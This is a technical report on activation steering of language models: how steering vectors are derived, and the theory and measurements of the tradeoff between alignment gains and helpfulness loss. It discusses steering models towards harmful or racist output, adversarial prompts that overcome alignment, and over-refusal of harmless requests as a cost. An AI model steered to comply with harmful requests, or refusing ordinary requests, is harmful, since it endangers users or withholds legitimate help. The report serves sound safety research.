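# The cost in helpfulness of aligning language models by activation steering

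## What is activation steering, and how are its gain and its cost measured?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it runs. It does not change the weights the model learned in training. A developer can use steering to make a model refuse harmful requests more often or agree with racist statements less often, and can strengthen, weaken or turn off the effect for each request. The technique is part of representation engineering, the wider practice of finding directions in a model's internal state that represent concepts and using them to read or control behaviour.

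Steering also reduces helpfulness, because the added vector disturbs other things the model was computing. A model steered towards refusal, for example, may get worse at answering questions about law or writing code. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) proposed that alignment rises linearly with the size of the added vector while helpfulness falls quadratically. If the theory is right, a small vector improves alignment more than it reduces helpfulness. Testing this takes care, because researchers measure the vector's size in different units, and "alignment" and "helpfulness" each stand for a handful of specific tests.

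### From token to probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the final vector is, as McCormick (2025) describes it, the input embedding plus a weighted sum of everything the layers contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the hidden state. The hidden state has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers.

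To pick the next token, the model multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely.

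Since the layers work by adding vectors to a stream, a researcher can add one too, though the output may not be sensible. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that adding values to roughly chosen memory locations in most programs would produce rubbish. They hypothesize that a network represents features of its input as directions, and that the direction for, say, love as against hate stays about the same across many inputs. If so, a push along that direction means roughly the same thing wherever it is applied.

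### The steering step

One step of steering replaces the hidden state h with h + r·v, where v is the steering vector and r is the steering coefficient. As a toy example, suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry", either of which might begin the answer to a harmful request. The logit of "Sure" is the first number and the logit of "Sorry" is the second.

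Let h = (2, 1) before steering. The logits are then 2 and 1, and softmax gives "Sure" 73% and "Sorry" 27%. Now take v = (−0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1 that points away from "Sure" and towards "Sorry". With r = 2, steering adds (−1.2, 1.6), which changes the state to (0.8, 2.6) and raises "Sorry" to 86%. With r = 1, "Sorry" rises to only 60%. A negative coefficient pushes the state the other way, so at r = −1 "Sorry" drops to 8%.

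In a real model, the vector is usually added at a middle layer, and the later layers then process the altered state, so one can't work out the final probabilities from the vector as easily as this. The choice of layer matters a good deal. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found that similar depths worked best in two other models, but that in Qwen2.5 7B the 17th to 19th of its 28 layers did. One also has to decide which tokens to steer. Turner and colleagues added their vector at the opening positions of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt.

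The basic operation adds the vector in the same way for every request, whether the question is about tax law or explosives.

### Where the vector comes from

Before 2023, researchers mostly found steering vectors by optimisation, running a separate search for each one. In August 2023, Turner and colleagues showed that subtracting hidden states could be enough. They ran GPT-2-XL on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, recorded the hidden states, and subtracted the "Hate" state from the "Love" state. When they added the resulting vector, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding the "Love" state without subtracting the "Hate" state had little effect.

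A single pair of prompts makes for a noisy vector, because the two differ in more than the intended concept. Panickssery and colleagues, whom later papers usually cite under the name Rimsky, averaged over hundreds of pairs in December 2023. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters attached. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. The letter for "yes" shows corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and the letter for "no" shows the opposite. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states at the two letters, the steering vector is

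v = (1/N) · Σ (h⁺ − h⁻),

the mean of the differences over N pairs. The question is the same within each pair, so most of what has nothing to do with the behaviour cancels. The computation takes less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

Between those two papers, Zou and colleagues (2023) published *Representation Engineering*, which gave the wider field its name and covered concepts from honesty to emotion. One of their methods, which Wolf and colleagues also use, takes the same paired differences but extracts their first principal component, the vector v of length 1 that maximises the average of (v · (h⁺ − h⁻))². This is often close to the mean difference, but not always. For example, if the only two differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), their mean is (1, 0), the part they share. Their first principal component is (0, 1), because the average square is largest in that direction, even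 though the two differences have opposite signs along it. Since v and −v give the same average, researchers also have to check which one increases the behaviour.

Whatever the formula, the examples have to differ in a way that the model itself distinguishes. For the chat version of Llama 2 13B, which has had safety training, Wolf and colleagues could contrast harmful requests with harmless ones. The base version had no such training and complied with both kinds, so this contrast gave no direction towards refusing. They had to contrast good and bad *responses* to harmful requests instead.

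The remaining source of vectors, the sparse autoencoder, needs no pairs. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's hidden states from a large dictionary of features, most of them inactive at any one moment. Each feature has a direction in the hidden state. A researcher reads the texts on which a feature is active, decides what it seems to represent, and adds its direction to the stream, so the step is still h + r·v. This is called feature steering, and Anthropic used it on its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

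### Coefficient, norm and relative strength

Steering strength can refer to any of three quantities. The coefficient is the signed number r. The norm, or length, of the added vector is |r| times the length of v, so it equals |r| only if v has length 1. The relative strength is that norm divided by the typical norm of the hidden state at the same layer. In the toy model, r = 2 adds a vector of norm 2 to a state of norm 2.24, so the relative strength is 0.89.

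Papers nearly always give the coefficient, and a coefficient means little outside its own paper:

| Source | What the coefficient multiplies | Where the vector goes | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Raw difference between two prompts | One layer, opening positions of the prompt | Search usually from 3 to 20 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Mean difference, rescaled to one norm for all behaviours | One layer, every position after the prompt | Mostly −1 and 1 |
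| Wolf and colleagues | Vector of length 1 | Each steered layer | 2.5 is enough to flip the sign of the alignment score |
| Raj | Mean difference, rescaled to the average norm at its layer | One layer, every position from the start of the answer | −2 to 2 |

Even under a single convention, the same coefficient can give different relative strengths across layers and models. Panickssery and colleagues note that the norm of the residual stream generally rises exponentially from layer to layer. If the norm doubles between two layers, the same addition has half the relative strength at the later one. Raj found that the scale of hidden states also differs between models, and therefore reports relative strength next to every coefficient.

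Relative strength varies widely in practice. Raj fixed it at 0.20 to compare depths fairly. Turner and colleagues found that their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, at coefficient 10 in GPT-2-XL, had nearly ten times the norm of the state it was added to, and the text still made sense. Turner and colleagues changed only a few opening positions, whereas Raj's intervention covers the whole answer, so the nearly fifty-fold difference between these values doesn't directly measure the difference in force. Relative strength is the best single measure available, but it should be reported with the layer and the positions.

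Wolf and colleagues' theory gives every steering vector a length of 1, so the coefficient is the norm of what is added at each steered layer. Their formulas also include a model-specific constant that converts this norm into a change in the last hidden state. The shape of their curves may hold across models, but the coefficient at which a curve bends applies only to the model in which they measured it.

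### Measuring the gain

In their theory, Wolf and colleagues measure alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. They call this the behaviour expectation; this report calls it the alignment score. It runs from −1 (always misaligned) to +1 (always aligned). A model that gives an aligned answer 70% of the time and a misaligned one 30% of the time scores 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. If "Sorry" counts as the aligned answer in the toy model, steering at r = 2 raises the score from −0.46 to +0.72. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues sampled full responses to harmful instructions and counted how many refused and how many complied. For racism, they gave the model racist statements and counted how many responses disagreed and how many agreed.

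Other results are easy to convert to alignment scores when there are only two possible answers, because a probability p of the aligned answer is a score of 2p − 1. Panickssery and colleagues report that adding their corrigibility vector to Llama 2 13B Chat, with a multiplier of 1, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, which moves the alignment score from +0.14 to +0.66.

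An average score over many requests doesn't show whether a model refuses the same requests every time, which matters for safety. A score of +0.4 could come from a model that refuses each harmful request 70% of the time, or from one that always refuses 70% of harmful requests and never refuses the rest. Someone who can repeat a request will eventually get the first model to comply with any of them.

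Work on deliberate attacks uses the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer. If every answer is either harmful or aligned, the alignment score on those prompts is 1 minus twice the attack success rate, so a rate of 30% again gives +0.4. This formula no longer holds when steering makes a model incoherent. Gibberish doesn't count as a harmful answer, so an incoherent model can have a very low attack success rate. The rate therefore means little without a measure of lost helpfulness.

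A common test for social bias is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A typical item describes two people, perhaps one old and one young, who both tried to book a taxi with a phone app, and asks which of them had trouble using it. In one version the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct reply is "can't tell", and a model that keeps choosing the old person is relying on a stereotype. In the other version the text gives the answer, which sometimes goes against the stereotype. BBQ yields an accuracy and a bias score, which is zero when the answers lean neither toward the stereotype nor against it. A model could get a bias score near zero by replying "can't tell" to everything, but its accuracy on the second version would then drop to zero.

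### Measuring the cost

Wolf and colleagues define helpfulness as the probability that the model answers a query correctly. The query should be unrelated to the behaviour that the vector targets, because the aim is to measure how steering affects everything else.

Their main test is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets 25%. They recorded the probability of the correct letter in subjects such as international law and medical genetics. Panickssery and colleagues also used MMLU, but they cut each question down to two options. This raises chance to 50%, so their scores aren't directly comparable with four-option scores. Llama 2 13B Chat gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering, and between 0.57 and 0.65 with their various vectors added or subtracted.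 In the worst case, 0.57 after they subtracted the hallucination vector, the model lost almost half of its margin over guessing. Some of that loss may be noise, because they sampled only ten questions per subject, but their conclusion that steering has no significant effect on MMLU seems too generous to me.

Multiple choice needs only one token. For longer answers Wolf and colleagues turned to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that a model passes if its code runs correctly. Small losses can pile up here. If a program needs 50 tokens in a row to be right and each has a 99% chance, the whole succeeds about 61% of the time; at 98% per token it succeeds 36% of the time. (Real programs allow more than one right wording, so this overstates the effect.)

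Neither benchmark measures whether the text is still readable. Turner and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is low when a separate language model predicts the text well. When they steered OPT, another Meta model, away from toxic text, perplexity rose from 8.9 to 13.8, while for Llama 3 8B it rose only from 6.3 to 6.7. Part of any such rise is unavoidable, because a film review that starts out hostile and ends in praise is hard to predict however well it is written. People or another language model can judge the text instead. Panickssery and colleagues used both, with GPT-4 as the model, and saw quality drop at larger multipliers, so they used a smaller range.

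These measures are much narrower than what people mean by a helpful assistant. They leave out tone, patience and a grasp of what the user wants. A high MMLU score does not even guarantee other measurable skills. Raj found settings that passed MMLU and two similar benchmarks but lost accuracy on arithmetic word problems. The measures can also miss over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which is a particular concern when steering towards safety. Wolf and colleagues' main test compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, so refusing is not an option. A model could keep its full score on medical genetics in that test and still refuse to answer a student who asks about the subject in her own words.

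## Why does alignment rise with the size of the steering vector?

A steering vector raises the logits of some answers relative to others. If each unit increase in the vector's coefficient raises the relative logits of aligned answers by the same amount, the odds of an aligned answer grow exponentially, and the alignment score follows an S-shaped curve with a nearly straight middle. Wolf and colleagues prove a lower bound of this shape in their Theorem 1, using two assumptions about the last hidden state. Other researchers have since found a similar curve in several models, though it describes averages over many requests better than single requests.

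### What the theorem assumes

Let h be the last hidden state before steering, and let uᵢ be the output matrix's row for token i, so the token's logit is the dot product h · uᵢ. Wolf and colleagues start with one-token answers, each either aligned or misaligned. Steering the earlier layers with coefficient r changes h by a vector δ.

They assume that the length of this movement is proportional to the coefficient:

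|δ| = λ|r|,

where λ is a constant for a given model and request. They also assume that the movement separates good answers from bad ones. For every aligned token i and every misaligned token j,

(δ / |δ|) · (uᵢ − uⱼ) > Δ.

Each unit of movement raises the logit of any aligned token by at least Δ more than that of any misaligned token. Δ is the margin. In the toy model of the previous section, steering acts directly on the last hidden state, so λ is 1. Each unit raises the logit of "Sorry" by 0.8 and lowers that of "Sure" by 0.6, so the margin is 1.4.

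At small coefficients, the change in the logits is nearly proportional to the coefficient. Wolf and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Llama 2 13B and its chat version and measured the norm of the change in the full logit vector. It grew linearly, by 40 to 60 per unit of coefficient. Because Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this means a typical token's logit changes by only 0.2 or 0.3 per unit. However, they tested this on exam questions, while Theorem 1 concerns harmful requests and racist statements.

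The margin is a much stronger requirement. Researchers usually compute a steering vector from hidden states at middle layers, and a direction that separates harmful from harmless *texts* there doesn't necessarily separate "Sorry" from "Sure" at the output. Wolf and colleagues expect that it will, and their theorem depends on that separation.

### From the softmax to the bound

The softmax makes each token's probability proportional to its weight, e raised to the power of its logit. Moving the hidden state by δ adds δ · uᵢ to the logit of token i, which multiplies its weight by exp(δ · uᵢ). *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the same kind of exponential factor for a simplified network.

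Let R be the probability of a misaligned answer divided by the probability of an aligned one. The softmax divides both by the same sum, which cancels, so only the weights matter. Because of the margin, steering multiplies the weight of every aligned token by at least exp(Δλr) times as much as the weight of any misaligned token. If R₀ is the ratio without steering, then

R ≤ R₀ · exp(−Δλr).

The alignment score is B = (1 − R)/(1 + R), since every answer counts as aligned or misaligned. A smaller R means a higher B, so

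B ≥ (1 − R₀ · exp(−Δλr)) / (1 + R₀ · exp(−Δλr)).

The right-hand side is a hyperbolic tangent, the S-shaped function tanh x = (1 − exp(−2x))/(1 + exp(−2x)), which rises from −1 to +1. Its inverse is arctanh. If B₀ is the score without steering, R₀ equals exp(−2 · arctanh B₀), and matching the exponents gives

B ≥ tanh(Δλr/2 + arctanh B₀).

The proof in the appendix of Wolf and colleagues ends with this line. In the main text, however, they print

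B ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀),

without the division by 2. The printed version is wrong, and the toy model is a counterexample. Its score starts at −0.46 and its margin is 1.4, so at r = 2 the printed formula gives a minimum of 0.98. The actual score is 0.72, exactly the value that the appendix formula gives. Another theorem in the same appendix, which allows neutral answers as a third category, also reduces to the version with the half when no answer is neutral.

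Restoring the division by 2 keeps the shape of the curve but doubles the coefficient needed for any given gain. For example, if Δλ = 1 and the model gives an aligned answer 25% of the time (B₀ = −0.5), the printed formula gives 0.90 at r = 2 and the appendix formula gives 0.42.

| Coefficient r | B₀ = −0.5, as printed | B₀ = −0.5, from the proof | B₀ = −0.99, from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.99 |
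| 1 | 0.42 | −0.05 | −0.97 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.42 | −0.93 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.57 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.34 |

### Only the middle of the curve is straight

At r = 0, the printed formula has a slope of (1 − B₀²)Δλ, and the appendix formula has half that slope. The factor 1 − B₀² is 1 for a model equally likely to behave well or badly, 0.75 at B₀ = −0.5, and 0.02 at B₀ = −0.99.

A model that nearly always complies with a harmful request therefore gains almost no alignment from the first unit of steering. With Δλ = 1, raising its score from −0.99 to zero takes a coefficient of about 5.3, compared with 1.1 for a model that starts at −0.5. The curve also flattens at the top, where a model that already refuses 99% of the time has a score of 0.98 and a slope factor of 0.04.

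Between scores of −0.5 and +0.5, the factor never drops below 0.75, so the rise can fairly be called linear there. Outside that range, only the logarithm of the odds keeps rising at a steady rate. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge the flat start, but their case for small vectors relies on the linear rise, so it is strongest for a model in the middle of the curve. Small vectors raise alignment least on the most worrying requests, those with which the model is almost certain to comply.

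### The guarantee against adversarial prompts

Since tanh approaches 1, enough steering should bring the score as close to 1 as one likes. Wolf and colleagues state this as Corollary 1 and present it as an advantage over alignment by prompting, which earlier theoretical work by four of them had shown that a long enough adversarial prompt can undo. To bring the score above 1 − ε, with the missing half restored, the coefficient must satisfy

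r > (2/Δλ) · (arctanh(1 − ε) − arctanh B₀).

For B₀ = −0.5, Δλ = 1 and a target of 0.9, this is 4.04.

The required coefficient depends on the prompt's starting score, B₀, and rises by 2.3/Δλ with every tenfold drop in the odds of an aligned answer. If a developer chooses a coefficient of 4.04 and an attacker finds a prompt that starts at −0.99, the guaranteed score is only −0.55. So no single coefficient works for every prompt, although each prompt has one that does. Corollary 1 obscures this because it covers prompts that start *below* some negative number γ but substitutes γ for B₀ in the formula. That substitution is valid only for prompts that start at γ or above.

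The two assumptions must also hold for the attacker's prompt, at whatever coefficient that prompt requires. Wolf and colleagues claim proportionality only for small coefficients. They point out that steady growth of |δ| would be enough, but scores can get arbitrarily close to 1 only if that growth is also unbounded. In Llama models it is bounded, because the last step before the output matrix rescales the hidden state to a roughly constant length.

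The required coefficient grows only slowly with the length of the answer. For an answer of at most N tokens, the paper's Theorem 6 adds ln(N)/Δλ to the coefficient, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens when Δλ = 1. But the theorem requires the margin to hold at every token, and much of a refusal consists of words like "the" that are neither aligned nor misaligned in themselves.

A margin without exceptions is unrealistic in a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, and Wolf and colleagues relax it in their Theorem 3. They allow some misaligned tokens to move the wrong way, gaining on aligned ones by up to M per unit of movement. Before steering, these tokens may have at most a fraction s of the aligned tokens' total probability. The lower bound then drops by a tolerance ε and applies only while

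r < ln(ε/2s) / (Mλ).

Past this limit, the exceptions may grow enough to cancel more of the gain than ε allows. If s is 0.001, ε is 0.1 and Mλ is 1, the limit is 3.9, just short of the 4.04 needed in the example above. At very large coefficients, the softmax puts nearly all the probability on the token whose logit rises fastest, so if that token is misaligned, more steering eventually makes the model worse. With a soft margin, the bound therefore holds only over a limited range of coefficients and doesn't guarantee that enough steering will work.

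### What Wolf and colleagues measured

In their main alignment experiments, Wolf and colleagues ran four tests on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base version to be less harmful in one test and less racist in another, and the chat version to be more harmful in a third and more racist in the fourth. They computed each vector from 128 contrast pairs, using harmful instructions from AdvBench and stereotyped statements from StereoSet. For racism, each pair consisted of one statement with two replies, one endorsing it and one calling it false and racist. They added the harm vectors at nine layers and the racism vectors at twenty, then averaged the results over 100 test items per behaviour.

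The scores followed a tanh-like curve in all four tests. Wolf and colleagues also ran Llama 3.1 8B, but they show alignment curves only for its Instruct version, again steered towards harm and racism. So only two of the six curves show steering making a model safer, and both come from the base version of Llama 2. In theory the direction of steering doesn't matter, because one can swap the labels "aligned" and "misaligned" in Theorem 1. But developers mostly want to make a chat model resist attacks better, which none of the six curves measures.

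The theory also fits the data less closely than the curves suggest. Wolf and colleagues got values of Δλ from 0.5 to 3 when they left it free in fitting the tanh curve, but only 0.1 to 0.4 when they estimated it directly on a few harmful instructions. For the direct estimate, they took the 40 most likely tokens with steering and the 40 most likely without, treated one group as aligned and the other as misaligned, and measured how fast the two groups' average logits moved apart.

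They attribute the gap to how they drew the direct estimate, which is the slope of a straight line that has to stay below the measured separation over a wide range of coefficients. Most of the change in alignment happens in a narrower range, where the separation grows faster. This explanation is plausible, but the true gap is probably wider. They averaged over each group of tokens, while the theorem needs the worst pair, which has a smaller margin. And if they fitted the formula as printed, restoring the factor of one half doubles the fitted values to between 1 and 6. The measured margin is therefore a poor guide to how fast alignment will rise, though none of this refutes Theorem 1, since a model can always do better than a lower bound.

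Wolf and colleagues used greedy decoding for the harmfulness curves, so the model always picked the most likely token. Its response to each instruction therefore switches from compliance to refusal (or back) at a single coefficient, and the curves look smooth only because they average over 100 instructions with different switching points. Their steepness depends on both the margin and how much the instructions' starting odds vary.

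### The same curve in other models

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) derives almost the same formula in a different way. It treats steering as a change in the model's prior belief in a concept, such as a psychopathic persona. Each unit of steering adds a constant amount to the log-odds of that concept. Converted to an alignment score, this gives the appendix formula as an equality.

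Their test is cleaner because they read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly instead of decoding greedily. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of answering in character rose along an S-curve on five persona datasets, and the rise was roughly linear for coefficients between −1 and 1. A statistical model with four fitted parameters predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98, and did equally well on the 70B version. They varied the number of examples in the prompt as well as the steering, so the 0.98 covers both. The S-curve held for coefficients up to 1.5 or 3, depending on the dataset. At much larger coefficients, the answers drifted back towards chance, which neither theory predicts.

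The relationship is also partly linear for answers longer than one token. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the log-odds of whole answers that expressed a concept against answers that did not, in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. As the steering vector grew, the log-odds rose linearly at first, then levelled off. Their formula usually explains more than 95% of the variation, but it has up to nine adjustable parameters, so fitting the data this well is not a demanding test.

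### Requests that move the wrong way

When a question has only two possible answers, one can check the margin directly, because the gap between their logits has to grow for steering to work. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets, each covering a different behaviour. Steering moved the gap in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, in line with *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), which introduced the term "anti-steerable" for such inputs.

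The margin assumption is false for these questions. The average still rises because the other questions gain more than these lose, but it can't reach 1. If a third of the questions became fully misaligned and the rest fully aligned, the average score would level off at +0.33. The average can therefore follow a curve like the one in Theorem 1 even when steering reduces alignment on many questions.

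The size of the margin seems to depend on how consistently the contrast pairs differ. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measured how fast the logit gap grows with the coefficient, which for a two-answer question amounts to measuring Δλ. Across six models and 38 datasets, this slope correlated at 0.76 with a signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared length of the mean difference between positive and negative hidden states divided by the total variance within the two groups. The ratio accounts for a little over half of the variation in the slope, though a correlation doesn't show that cleaner separation causes better steering.

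*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) appears to be a counterexample, since it reports no meaningful relationship, over 50 behaviours, between steering quality and the distance separating positive from negative examples. But that distance is not very informative if the individual examples are widely scattered, and the signal-to-noise ratio corrects for that scatter. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes unreliable steering mainly to inconsistency in the direction of the differences between examples, not in their size.

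Even a consistent direction can fail if it has no effect on the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored concepts by how accessible they are to the model's output step, and this score predicted the largest effect of steering with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Some concepts were present in the hidden states, but their directions did not match those that affect the output, and steering along them had no effect. For such a concept, Δ is close to zero, so a larger coefficient does not increase alignment.

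## Why does helpfulness fall, and is the fall quadratic?

Steering changes the logits of every token, including those that answer questions unconnected with the target behaviour. If the changes favour right and wrong answers equally often, most gains and losses on single questions cancel, and the remaining average loss grows with the square of the coefficient. Wolf and colleagues state a quadratic law in their Theorem 2, but they prove only a minimum loss, which doesn't rule out a large loss from small vectors. Under stricter assumptions, a second-order calculation shows that small vectors reduce helpfulness only slightly. The measurements so far are consistent with a quadratic fall near zero, though few of them could distinguish it from other shapes.

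### Random noise on the likely answers

Suppose a developer steers a model towards refusing harmful requests, and a user asks it about medical genetics. The vector still moves the last hidden state by some δ, so the logit of each answer i changes by δ · uᵢ. Wolf and colleagues see no reason why this movement should favour the correct answer over a wrong one, or the reverse. Their Assumption 3 therefore treats the changes as noise. For the T most likely tokens, the numbers

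Xᵢ = (δ / |δ|) · uᵢ

are random draws from one continuous distribution with variance σ². As in Theorem 1, the length of the movement is λ|r|, so the logit of a likely token changes by λ|r|Xᵢ, with a standard deviation of λσ|r|.

"Random" here refers to variation across questions and answers. For a given model, vector and question, each logit changes by the same amount every time the model runs.

Under this assumption, Theorem 2 says that the probability of the correct answer at coefficient r satisfies

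P(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 − ε) · (1 + (λσβ)²r²/2)).

| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | Probability of the correct answer without steering | Depends on the question |
| ε | Probability that the model gives to tokens outside the T most likely | About 0.1 when T is 10 |
| λ | Distance that the last hidden state moves per unit of coefficient | Depends on the model and question |
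| σ | Standard deviation of the Xᵢ | λσ is 0.1 to 0.5 in Llama 2 13B |
| β | Typical gap between the correct answer's X and the others, in units of σ | About 0.8 by Wolf and colleagues' estimate |
| α | Smaller share when wrong answers split into those that gain on the correct one and those that lose | At most 0.5 |

The product λσβ sets how fast the bound falls, while α and ε set where it starts.

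### The proof

Steering multiplies the softmax weight of each token by exp(λ|r|Xᵢ). Dividing everything by the correct answer's factor gives an exact formula,

P(r) = P₀ / (P₀ + Σ Pᵢ · exp(x(Xᵢ − X_c))),

where x = λ|r|, X_c belongs to the correct answer, and the sum runs over the wrong ones. The rest of the proof replaces this sum with something smaller and simpler. A smaller denominator makes the fraction larger, so each step moves the bound further above the true probability.

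Wolf and colleagues first drop every wrong token outside the top T. They split the remaining wrong answers into those that gain on the correct one, with total probability P₊, and those that lose to it, with total probability P₋. Let c₊ be the average of Xᵢ − X_c in the first group, weighted by probability, and c₋ the same average in the second, which is negative. Because the exponential function is convex, its average is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). The wrong answers therefore contribute at least

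P₊ · exp(c₊x) + P₋ · exp(c₋x).

The next step replaces both P₊ and P₋ with the smaller one, and α is that smaller value expressed as a share. This leaves exp(c₊x) + exp(c₋x) as a common factor. Wolf and colleagues bound that factor from below by 1 + c²x²/2, where c is the smaller of c₊ and |c₋|. Writing c as σβ gives the theorem.

The argument works only if both groups contain at least one answer. Since all the Xᵢ come from the same distribution, the correct answer's value is equally likely to have any rank among the T values, so the chance that it ranks first or last, which would leave one group empty, is 2/T. The theorem therefore covers 80% of questions when T is 10, but only 50% when the model chooses among four letters (T = 4).

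### What the bound can't show

Theorem 2 gives only an upper bound on helpfulness, so a model that lost all its abilities at r = 0.1 would still satisfy it. Wolf and colleagues infer from the flat top of the parabola that small vectors leave performance "relatively unharmed", but that conclusion needs a *lower* bound on helpfulness, which they don't prove. They argue for small vectors by comparing a minimum gain in alignment, from Theorem 1, with a minimum loss in helpfulness. This can't establish that the gain is larger than the loss, because the actual loss could be well above its minimum.

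The bound also starts too high. For a question with P₀ = 0.7, the most favourable α of 0.5 and an ε of 0.1, it is 0.84 before any steering. It falls to 0.7 only when λσβ·r reaches 1.56. Wolf and colleagues fitted values of λσβ from 0.33 to 0.66 to their data, which puts the coefficient r at that point between 2.4 and 4.7. Below that coefficient, the theorem doesn't rule out that steering leaves helpfulness unchanged or even increases it.

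Wolf and colleagues reply that the bound is tight for questions the model nearly always gets right, because the overshoot at r = 0 is never more than 1 − P₀. The overshoot is small for those questions, but the loss that one would use the bound to detect is also small. P₀ cancels when one solves for the coefficient at which the bound first implies a loss, so that coefficient is the same for easy and hard questions.

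The bound is quadratic only because of a simplification in the last step of the proof. The factor exp(c₊x) + exp(c₋x) is larger than exp(cx), which expands to 1 + cx + c²x²/2 and further positive terms. Wolf and colleagues keep the 1 and the squared term and discard the rest. Keeping the whole exponential would have given a stronger bound, which falls linearly at small coefficients and exponentially at large ones.

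### Why the average loss can still be quadratic

The following derivation is a better argument for a quadratic loss. It is this report's own and doesn't appear in Wolf and colleagues' paper.

Let the possible answers have probabilities Pᵢ, with P_c for the correct one, and suppose steering adds r·zᵢ to the logit of answer i. Expanding the softmax to second order in r gives

P_c(r) ≈ P_c · [1 + r(z_c − m) + r²((z_c − m)² − v)/2],

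where m = ΣPᵢzᵢ is the average change in the logits per unit of coefficient, weighted by probability, and v = ΣPᵢ(zᵢ − m)² is their variance. The first-order term is linear. On a single question, a small vector helps if it raises the correct answer's logit by more than the average and hurts if it raises it by less. Reversing the vector reverses the effect.

Now take the zᵢ to be independent across answers and questions, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Averaged over many questions, the linear term disappears. Writing Q for ΣPᵢ², the average of (z_c − m)² is s²(1 − 2P_c + Q) and the average of v is s²(1 − Q). Half the difference is s²(Q − P_c), so

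average change ≈ s²r² · P_c · (Q − P_c).

For example, suppose a four-choice question has probabilities of 0.7 for the correct answer and 0.1 for each of the others, with s = 0.2 and r = 2.5. Then s²r² is 0.25 and Q is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. The average change is 0.25 × 0.7 × (0.52 − 0.70) ≈ −0.03, so the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.70 to about 0.67. Halving the coefficient reduces the loss to a quarter of that size.

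The sign of the change depends on whether P_c is above or below Q. If the correct answer to the same question is instead one of those with probability 0.1, the average change is 0.25 × 0.1 × (0.52 − 0.10) = +0.01. Noise moves probability from the model's most probable answer to the others, which is an improvement whenever the most probable answer is wrong. A benchmark average combines losses on questions the model gets right with small gains on questions it gets wrong.

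For a calibrated model, one whose answers are right 70% of the time when it assigns them a probability of 70%, the losses are always at least as large as the gains. On questions like the one above, such a model would assign the correct answer an average probability of 0.52 without steering and 0.50 with it.

The next table uses the same noise and coefficient (sr = 0.5), with the remaining probability split equally among the three wrong answers. The last column is the standard deviation of the first-order term.

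| P_c without steering | Average change | Typical change on one question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.005 | ±0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0 | ±0.11 |
| 0.40 | −0.012 | ±0.14 |
| 0.70 | −0.032 | ±0.12 |
| 0.85 | −0.026 | ±0.07 |
| 0.99 | −0.002 | ±0.006 |

Steering causes no average loss when the model is only guessing, and very little when it is nearly certain. Between these extremes, the change on a single question is typically much larger than the average loss. At a probability of 0.70, it is typically 12 percentage points, about four times the average loss. A user who asks one question may therefore see a much larger effect, in either direction, than the benchmark score suggests.

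Longer answers lose more. In the earlier example of a 50-token program with a 99% chance per token, noise of this size lowers each token's probability by about a quarter of a percentage point on average. If the noise is independent from token to token, the chance of getting the whole program right falls from 61% to about 54%. The loss is still quadratic at small coefficients, but the curve is steeper. Wolf and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to answers of N tokens in a similar way, but their product bound holds only with a probability of at least 1 − 2N/T. With ten likely tokens at each step (T = 10), this expression is zero or negative for any answer of five tokens or more, so the bound guarantees nothing. The weaker bound that still holds is that a whole answer can't be more probable than any one of its tokens.

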